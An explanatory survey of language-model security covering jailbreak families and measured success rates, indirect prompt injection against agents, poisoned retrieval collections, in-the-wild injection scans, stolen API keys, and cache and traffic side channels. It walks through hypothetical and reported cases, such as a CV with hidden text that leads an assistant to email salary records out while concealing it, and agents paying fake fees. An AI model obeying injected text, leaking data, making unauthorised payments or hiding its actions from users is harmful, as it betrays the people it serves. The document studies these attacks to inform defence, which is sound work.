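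The two causes fit these results well, but the evidence is indirect because providers don't publish their training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually, provide evidence for mismatched generalisation. Many real jailbreaks probably exploit both causes, which makes the effects of each cause hard to separate.

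### From altered pictures to altered prompts

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. In the textbook definition, a classifier *f* correctly labels a picture *x* as *y*, and an adversarial input is a slightly different picture, *x* + δ, for which *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. The size of δ must stay below a small limit ε so that the picture still shows the same thing and the new label is a mistake.

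*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how such small changes can have such a large effect. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers. If the classifier's score for a label is roughly a weighted sum of them, an attacker can move each number by an amount ε, too small to see, in whichever direction raises the score. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which can be large because there are about 150,000 weights.

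Text is harder to alter unnoticed because an attacker has to swap, add or remove whole characters or words. In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues attacked text classifiers by changing individual characters.

A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a chatbot can reply with anything. Wei and colleagues therefore define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a request *P* that the model is supposed to refuse, by submitting a modified version, *P*′. The change has no size limit ε, since the attacker is the user and has nobody to hide it from, so *P*′ can be pages long. A jailbreak gets a model to use an ability it already has, whereas an altered picture makes a classifier err.

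It is also harder to tell whether the attack worked. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, read a sample of successful jailbreaks by hand. About a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of those still supplied the harmful content. Someone who read only the first lines would have counted them as failed attacks.

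Models that accept images are vulnerable to both altered pictures and jailbreaks. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, which converts pictures and text into vectors in a shared space. A picture can therefore influence the answer much as words do, and its pixels can again be altered in tiny steps. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey, attributes attacks on these models to the same two causes. For instance, a model may have had less training in refusing requests that arrive as pictures of text.

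### Families of jailbreak

Published jailbreaks differ in the access they need. The simplest are fixed templates, such as role play and encodings, which anyone can paste into a chat window.

**Automatically optimised text** comes from a program that searches for strings that make a model less likely to refuse. The original methods needed access to a model's parameters, but the strings often worked on other models too. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported success on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4. Those figures are out of date, but CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reported in September 2026 that jailbreaks found on small open models had transferred to leading commercial ones.

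**Rewriting by another model** requires only the ability to send text and read replies. An attacking model rewords the request, and in most versions it uses the target's earlier refusals as a guide. Franco found this method far more effective than fixed templates.

**Attacks through long or gradual conversations** also need only ordinary access. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports that attacks over several turns succeeded at least 7.89% of the time against every leading model tested. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses* describes a study led by the Alan Turing Institute in which a coding assistant rejected most direct harmful requests but complied with all of them when they were spread over several steps.

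### How current models perform

Franco's study compares several of these families on three Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. It used 7,826 harmful requests and an attacking model with its safeguards removed. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, and one attempt may include several rewordings of the same request.

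| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, with a search over many versions | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Rewriting, one version after another | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial test) | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed encodings and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fixed encodings and templates, which worked well in 2023, almost never worked here, apparently because safety training now covers the best-known gaps. Most of the attacks that still work give a plausible professional reason for a harmful request. These look more like a result of competing objectives than of gaps in safety training. Wei and colleagues suggest that fully fixing such failures may require building human values into pretraining instead of adding them afterwards.

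Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst overall, but part of the difference may come from the attacking model, which Franco replaced before testing it. Franco thinks the decline is real but is unsure of its size. The tests also left out some safeguards that a finished product would have, such as a developer's system prompt and output filters.

Fable 5 did well against the search attack because it replied to fewer prompts. In the two attacks that all three models faced, it replied to only 56% of prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got a reply, the search succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. A model can look robust by declining more prompts, but it will also turn away some honest users. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant to account for this by testing whether models refuse harmful requests,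 including under common attacks, and still answer harmless ones.

More recent models show a similar range. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that one attempt will get help with chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries with Gemini, or about 50 with GPT, for an even chance of getting help at least once.

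Resistance to jailbreaks can also be measured by the effort they take. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) said that the institute had jailbroken every leading model it tested. For some models, however, the time required had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. On one model, getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological weapons and ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Davies attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few subjects. A model's score on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

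### Universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak may work for one request or for nearly any request on a subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of a set of 72 requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

Providers have good reason to worry more about universal jailbreaks than about those that work for only one request. Someone planning an attack has many questions, most of which arise from earlier answers, and would need a new single-request jailbreak for each. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once, and whoever finds it can share it with people who could never have found it themselves. In this respect it resembles a conventional software exploit. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association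 of AI developers, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities. It considers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI assembled 67 publicly known or adapted techniques and tested 1,000 random combinations on leading models in the summer of 2026. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those rates, an attacker with the same software would spend about $58 to find one for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of 500 combinations that an experienced tester chose by hand, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. These counts are probably too low, because the automatic judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample.

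Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, puts the cost of finding one at about $14,000 or more.

That result covers only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target's replies because these took too many resources to run at that scale. Testers who could adapt their attacks did better against GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's safety report, as relayed by Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated those specific attacks.

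Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreak techniques instead of copying them because they expect providers to block the exact text of known jailbreaks. Not every provider takes this modest step. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model still worked, unmodified, on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Narrow jailbreaks can matter too. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

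### Are the answers any use to an attacker?

A jailbreak does little harm if the answer is wrong or if the attacker could have found it with a search engine, and both are sometimes the case.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested accuracy without having to judge weapon designs. They made models refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers against the known solutions. The "tax" is the share of accuracy lost:

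tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

A model that normally answers 90% of questions correctly but only 60% when jailbroken loses a third of its accuracy. This loss reached 92% for some methods that heavily reword the request, and was minimal for one that fills the context with sample conversations. A jailbreak can therefore have a high attack success rate even when many of the answers it produces are useless.

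The objection that jailbreaks make a model less capable has become weaker as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of mostly biological questions. On average, the jailbreaks reduced performance by 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and by 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Smaller models often failed to decode a disguised question, while larger ones decoded it and had capacity left to answer. The strongest jailbreak, which was optimised automatically, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so they had little incentive to exaggerate the problem. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

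Their questions were multiple-choice, however, and real projects are longer. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average. By contrast, the AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 that kept working through long hacking tasks and did not appear to reduce the model's performance.

It is harder to test whether the information is available elsewhere. Nikolić and colleagues note that researchers often can't tell whether an internet search would have worked as well, and Timm and colleagues didn't measure how much their jailbroken answers would help anyone. Timm's team asked outside experts to review half of their requests, to exclude those with an ordinary legitimate use. The experts agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where the same facts may appear in a textbook.

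An attacker whom Claude refuses can also try another model, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where 98% to 100% of attacks succeeded in the FAR.AI test. If both models can answer a question, jailbreaking the better-protected one gains the attacker little. Jailbreaks matter for tasks that only the strongest models can do, and for agents, which can take actions for the attacker that a search engine can't.

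## What is prompt injection, and how serious is it for agents?

Indirect prompt injection matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent acts with its user's permissions and the user may never notice.

### From direct to indirect injection

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Many applications at the time added the user's text to the end of a fixed instruction, such as one to translate the text into French. Users discovered that if they typed their own instruction, the model often followed it instead of the fixed one. The damage was usually small, perhaps a silly reply or a disclosed system prompt, because the model could only write text.

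Once developers connected models to search engines and inboxes, someone other than the user could carry out a prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) named this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits that paper and an earlier one by Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with formalising the distinction between direct and indirect attacks.

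An indirect attacker usually can't observe the system they are targeting. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV, for example, can't see the recruitment assistant's system prompt, doesn't know which tools it has, and may never learn what it did with the CV. But the applicant can send the same CV to hundreds of firms at almost no cost.

### A CV with hidden instructions

Suppose an applicant for the bookkeeping post adds a paragraph to a CV in white text on a white background, asking whatever model does the screening for a top score. The recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV. But the software that extracts the text for the model ignores colour, so the hidden paragraph enters the model's context with everything else.

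If the assistant can only write scores, the worst result is a wrong score, which could give the applicant an interview that should have gone to someone better qualified. A recruiter who reads the CV before sending the invitation will probably notice that someone with no bookkeeping experience scored nine out of ten, and can correct the mistake. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding a live personal website with hidden text instructing AI screeners to rate its owner as extremely qualified. Unit 42 describes "hire me" text in CVs as low-impact, but ranks manipulated hiring one step above pranks on its severity scale because it affects a real decision. The higher rating seems right for a firm that receives thousands of CVs and reads only the top twenty.

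Now suppose the firm also lets the assistant search its files and send e-mail, and the hidden paragraph asks for salary records instead of a high score. If the model complies, the attack goes like this:

1. The model reads the forty CVs, including the hidden paragraph, and outputs a request to search the firm's files.
2. The developer's code runs the search, because the recruiter has permission to see those files, and adds the results to the context.
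3. The model outputs a request to e-mail the results to an address given in the CV. The code sends the message, because sending e-mail is one of the assistant's jobs.
4. The model gives the recruiter a sensible ranking of the forty applicants.

Each tool request is valid on its own, and the recruiter sees only the ranking. Dziemian and colleagues call this concealment. Many agents show users a record of their tool calls, but the researchers think these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

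The model makes the same kind of mistake in both versions of the story, but the second does far more harm because the firm has connected more to the model. A researcher at the security company Forcepoint says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* that "the impact scales with AI privilege." Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, and in the second version the assistant has all three. Removing the file search would protect the salary records but not the other 39 CVs, which are already in the context. Removing the e-mail tool would remove the obvious way to send data out, but the applicant could still get a false score.

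### How hostile text reaches a model

Anyone can publish a web page, and an attacker can make theirs easier for agents to find. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site filled with search terms for a software library, so that an agent looking for the library was likely to land there. The page looked like ordinary documentation to a person, but it contained instructions for agents outside the visible area. In Unit 42's data, however, the most common way to deliver an injection was plain visible text (37.8%), sometimes in a page footer that few people read.

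An attacker who uses e-mail needs only the victim's address. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, points out that such an attack may not require the user to type anything. An assistant that summarises new mail every morning will read a hostile message before the user does. CVs, shared spreadsheets and comments in source code can carry the same kind of attack. Some researchers have hidden requests for favourable reviews in their own papers, in case a reviewer gives the paper to a model.

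One piece of hostile text can also affect many requests, for example through the tool descriptions in the context. If the recruitment firm adds a calendar tool from an outside supplier, the supplier's description goes into every request, even those unrelated to calendars. The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, may also be able to change the description after the firm has approved the tool.

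Some agents save notes to use in later sessions. If an injection gets the agent to save a note, its effect can outlast the page or e-mail it came from. Dziemian and colleagues cite security researcher Johann Rehberger's 2024 demonstration of such an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists a memory-poisoning demonstration among four that research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

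Another of those four required no hostile text. The security firm Manifold Security found that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's mail, documents and calendar. The extension could do this by forging the click that starts a built-in task, because the assistant's code didn't check whether the click was real. This is an ordinary software flaw that better code can remove. Here too, the harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do, and it is greater if the user has let the assistant act without asking.

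#### Poisoned retrieval collections

Many applications search a collection of documents before each answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The recruitment firm might keep every CV it has received, divided into passages. In a common design, software converts each passage and the recruiter's question into vectors, then copies the passages with vectors closest to the question's into the context.

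To poison such a collection, an attacker has to add a document to it, get the search to select that document for the right questions, and get the selected text to influence the answer. Adding a document is easy if a firm accepts CVs from the public. An applicant can improve the chance of selection by using words that recruiters are likely to search for, as honest applicants already do. The stored CV may then affect searches for other vacancies months later.

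A false statement in the document may be enough for an attack, even without an instruction. For example, the document could say that a worthless certificate is equivalent to a respected one, and a filter that looks for instructions would miss it.

Zscaler found a site that seems suited to poisoning a retrieval collection. The site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text with invented trust ratings to present itself as the official site. Zscaler gave the page to 26 models and asked which sites they trusted. When the context included the real DeBank site, no model accepted the fake. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the context included other web pages but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page. Zscaler supplied the pages directly instead of placing them in a retrieval collection, so the test covers only the last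 step of a poisoning attack. The results suggest that a poisoned document is more dangerous when the collection holds nothing to contradict it. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, a Zscaler research director advised developers to check and clean web content before adding it to a collection.

### A competition with 13 models

The best public evidence on how often these attacks work comes from a competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with several AI developers and government institutes from the UK and the US. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

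The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. They used four in a trial round and left those out of the main results, which cover 37 target behaviours. Each scenario had an ordinary user request, a place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker tried to cause. Some agents called tools, some worked on software, and some operated a graphical interface through screenshots. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. The attacker controls the text of a marketing e-mail and has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

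In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed. A program determined whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included concealing the attack from the user, and every score had to exceed 7. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model.

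Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. Anthropic's two smaller models were at 1.0% and 1.3%. The results look much worse when counted by behaviour instead of by attempt. Participants succeeded at least once on all 37 behaviours with Gemini 2.5 Pro and on 13 (35%) with Opus 4.5. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model as participants kept trying.

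The concealment rule lowers the figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its final reply satisfied the second judge in only about half of those. If an assistant e-mailed salary records to a stranger and then mentioned it to the recruiter, the attack would have counted as a failure, even though the stranger would have the records.

General ability explained little of the difference in attack success rates between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of hard science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think the model family and its training matter more. Anthropic, whose models did well, proposed the competition and advised on its design, but participants saw the models under random names, so it is hard to see how they could have favoured one.

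#### How far attacks transferred

After the competition, the organisers ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. These rates are much higher than the competition's because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

Whether an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that beating a well-trained model requires exploiting something basic in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough to beat a weak one. If so, a developer testing a weaker model will learn more from attacks that beat a stronger one.

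Some attacks needed hardly any adaptation. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Other attacks often failed when the organisers ran them again on the model they had originally targeted. The organisers ran each attack only once per model, so the rates for individual attacks are uncertain.

#### What the rates leave out

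The organisers switched off reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, for ten of the 13 models to be fair to those that lacked the feature. It stayed on for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. It isn't clear how much difference reasoning made. In the transfer test, attacks succeeded on Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it, which suggests a modest benefit. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had reasoning on and did worst of all.

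The conditions mostly favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while the applicant with the white text knows neither. The organisers also asked some providers to turn off the filters that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. The competition didn't test attacks spread over several turns, which might work better.

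Attacks also succeeded less often in scenarios built from real material. They succeeded in 2.5% of attempts on the software agents, whose scenarios came from transcripts of coding sessions, and in 4.8% on the tool-calling agents, whose tools were simulated. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the software scenarios resembled material the models had seen in safety training. The gap could mean that simulated tests exaggerate the danger somewhat, but the software scenarios also had different goals, so the comparison is rough.

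### Scores by autumn 2026

Models quickly became better at resisting these attacks. The Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) states that attacks carried over from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

That figure is more comparable to the transfer test results, in which carried-over attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A fall from 45% to under 1% is a large improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% is not a fair comparison because it counted fresh attempts by people who could revise them.

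Part of it may come from familiarity with the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on models with public parameters so that it could make its models more robust. A model trained on these attacks will resist them and similar ones but may still be vulnerable to new ones. Kurakin and colleagues reach a similar view, since their automated attacker still succeeded in about a third of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested. Other developers have also adopted the competition's scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from Reflection AI, includes them among its external pre-release tests. As more developers use the same attacks, a good score becomes weaker evidence that a model can resist unfamiliar ones.

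### Injection on the open web

Competition entrants attacked simulated inboxes and shops, and security researchers usually attack real products with their own accounts. Neither kind of test measures how often criminals use prompt injection, so several companies searched the public web for it.

Google searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, for prompt injections and published the results in April 2026. It first looked for typical phrases, then used Gemini to assess whether each one seemed out of place, and finally had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it. Unit 42's report, for example, contains sample injections and opens with an instruction asking AI agents not to obey them.

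The real injections were mostly pranks and attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business or keep AI agents away from a site. A few were meant to steal data, though Google judged at least one of these to be an experiment by its author. Others contained commands to delete files, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. Google found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The number of injections in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive also omits most social media, and the search could find only known phrases.

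Unit 42 describes 12 cases, including pages designed to make agents send money or delete databases, and classifies 14.2% of the injections in its data as attempts to destroy data. These findings sound more alarming, but Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted because it has little information about which attacks succeed. A web page comment containing an instruction for any AI to delete its database counts as critical, even if no agent has ever obeyed it. The advertisement case was the first of its kind that Unit 42 had seen, and it knew of no confirmed success against an AI system that checks advertisements. Forcepoint's researchers separately found ten live injections, some aimed at stealing access keys.

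Zscaler came closest to documenting payments caused by prompt injection. It describes a fake software library that told agents they needed a licence costing about three dollars and gave them ways to pay, including a cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in a closed environment without real funds. Four made the payment: two older Llama models from Meta, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test shows only that some models would have paid if given the means, although Zscaler calls it evidence of "measurable real-world impact".

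The wallet had received payments, but all were larger than the sum the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier schemes. The site also asked human visitors for money, so even a payment of the right amount would not prove that an agent had made it.

Even so, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, says that the two campaigns Zscaler found caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't support that. Unit 42's and Zscaler's reports also overlap, which can make the problem look more widespread than it is. One of Unit 42's 12 cases is a site selling running shoes, which Zscaler links to whoever created the fake software library.

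Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection attacks against AI agents. This is evidence of interest, and perhaps of a market, but it doesn't show that anyone has used such a tool successfully.

None of these investigations identified a person or company that had lost money or data to an injection on a web page. Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler both sell protection against such attacks, so they had little reason to play down the danger. But scans of public pages can't find hostile text in e-mails, CVs or private document stores, where an attacker can choose the victim. Victims may also not notice an attack if the agent's final reply looks normal. Zscaler's research director suspects that the attacker behind the fake library requested such a small payment to avoid fraud alerts and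 agents' spending limits, and recommends that a person approve every payment.

Google says serious attacks have been rare mainly because they weren't worth the effort. Injections were difficult to carry out, and even when one worked, the model often couldn't reliably complete the harmful action. Google expects more attacks and more sophisticated ones because agents have become more capable and attackers can now use their own agents to carry out attacks.

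## What risks come from renting the model as a shared service?

Prompt injection works by deceiving the model. A hosted service also has weaknesses that don't depend on deceiving the model, because the provider identifies customers by an API key, bills them by the token and serves many of them from the same machines.

### Stolen keys

The recruitment assistant identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a long string of characters that its software sends with every request. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, a thief can resell a stolen key, use computing power at the owner's expense, and hide their activity under the owner's name.

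Developers often leave keys in places where strangers can find them, such as published code, phone apps and containers (packaged software that others can download). A French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029, wrote a program that searched public containers for keys and checked which ones worked. The hacktivist spread requests across the working keys to blend in with their owners' traffic, and used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political organisations.

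GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One suspected affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. Affiliates also stole keys for AI services from companies they had broken into, and used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

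A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, used prompt injection to steal credentials from an AI vendor's sandbox, an isolated environment where the vendor ran automated evaluations. The planted instructions made the sandbox reveal its credentials, which included the vendor's keys for several model providers. The attacker switched to those keys and tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, aiming to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed.

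In all three cases, the keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's. Anthropic has an interest in stressing this, but it is also to be expected, because thousands of customers store keys, some less carefully than others. Even if a provider secures its own servers perfectly, a thief can still send it requests using a customer's key found in a phone app.

Much of the stolen access goes to resellers, who offer models at a discount or in countries the provider doesn't serve. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, sold what it described as cheap access to Claude. It secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and used the software it gave them to steal their Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers.

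Thieves have long used stolen accounts on ordinary cloud services to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. The usual precautions, such as keeping keys out of published code and setting spending limits, work for models too. But hiding behind someone else's account is more useful to a thief when using a model, because model providers monitor what customers ask for. If someone uses the recruitment firm's key to plan a break-in, the provider will record the requests under the firm's account, and the firm may lose that account.

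### What a shared cache reveals

Another customer may be able to learn about the firm's prompts by timing the model's replies. When the provider reuses stored results for the opening of a prompt, the reply starts sooner. If all customers share one cache of these results, an attacker can guess how a prompt begins, send that text and time the reply. A fast reply is a sign that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

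Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). To look for sharing between customers, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from an unrelated account. They compared the second prompt's response times with those for new random prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind. They counted a difference only if the probability of getting it by chance was below one in 100 million. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their users.

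Gu and colleagues couldn't find a practical way to extract an unknown prompt from cache timings, which limits the risk. An attacker would have to guess the prompt token by token, and one wrong token ruins every later guess. The researchers couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token from response times. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt caches the guess, so the second is fast whether or not anyone else sent it. Other researchers had extracted prompts in a simulation, but they needed over 200 measurements per token on average and had to clear the cache between measurements.

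An attacker can confirm a guess more easily than extract a prompt, but the guess has to match the prompt from the first token. To find out whether the recruitment firm had processed a certain CV, an attacker would need to reproduce everything that comes before the CV, including the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Gu and colleagues think that a known template with a blank for personal details would be more vulnerable.

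At least five providers made changes after hearing about these results, for instance by no longer sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI's current documentation says that the company doesn't share caches between organisations. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says the same of Anthropic, and adds that several platforms also separate the caches of workspaces within an organisation. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching* says that each customer project has its own cache for Claude models.

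These boundaries protect one developer from another, but not necessarily a developer's own users from each other. If the recruitment firm sold its assistant to fifty employers, the provider would treat all fifty as one organisation. OpenAI advises developers to give each customer a separate cache label, which helps prevent customers from probing one another's prompts.

A gateway that resells access to many models can create the same problem on a larger scale. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, which by default sends its customers' requests to providers under its own credentials. In November and December 2025, OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept accounts separate when Fahey used them directly. Through OpenRouter, one customer's prompts sped up another's replies from Fireworks, and Groq's usage reports showed it reusing text across customers. With such reports, an attacker may not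 need to time replies to detect the reuse.

The result for OpenAI was weaker. 4.8% of requests reused another account's text, below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for detecting sharing. But the prompts were random, so there should have been no reuse. Accounts were isolated again when customers used their own provider keys through OpenRouter. The providers had separated organisations from one another, as promised, but OpenRouter had put all its customers into one organisation. Fahey tested only one model per provider, and OpenRouter may have changed its system since.

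Gu and colleagues compare these attacks to two from ordinary computing, Meltdown and Spectre, which use the timing of processor caches to read another program's data. Cloud providers had to deal with those too, because their customers share processors. The fix for prompt caches is simpler, since a provider can keep each customer's cache separate. Gu and colleagues expect this to slow the service only slightly, because unrelated users seldom send prompts with long identical openings.

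### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone on the recruiter's Wi-Fi network, or at the internet provider, can see encrypted traffic without being able to read it. Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original + a constant

Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still generating it. Many services used to send each token in a separate packet, so the packet sizes revealed the token lengths. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into likely sentences. They accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which runs network and AI services, responded by adding text of random length to each message.

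Grouping tokens into larger packets also hides their individual lengths, but it doesn't always hide the topic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to tell the two kinds of conversation apart using only packet sizes and timing. The best program scored over 97% for 17 of the models, where 100% is perfect and guessing scores about 50%.

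McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well this would work for mass surveillance, where perhaps one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. The experiment was too small to establish this. A single false alarm among its 11,716 unrelated questions would correspond to about 0.85 per 10,000 conversations. If an eavesdropper caught 20% of the real cases at that rate, only about one in five flagged conversations would be about the topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively.

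Microsoft's announcement of this research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have deployed protections. OpenAI and Microsoft pad each message with random text, and Mistral does something similar. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure, its cloud platform, no longer practical. The technical paper looks less reassuring at first, because padding only reduced the attack's score on one Azure model from 97.5% to 92.9%.

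Microsoft's conclusion is still plausible, because an attack that scores 93% can be useless for finding something rare. The attack scored 93.4% on the same model in the main experiment. If one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic and the eavesdropper wanted to catch a tenth of those conversations, only 2.3% of the flagged conversations would be about it. An eavesdropper interested in one person could do better by watching many of that person's conversations.

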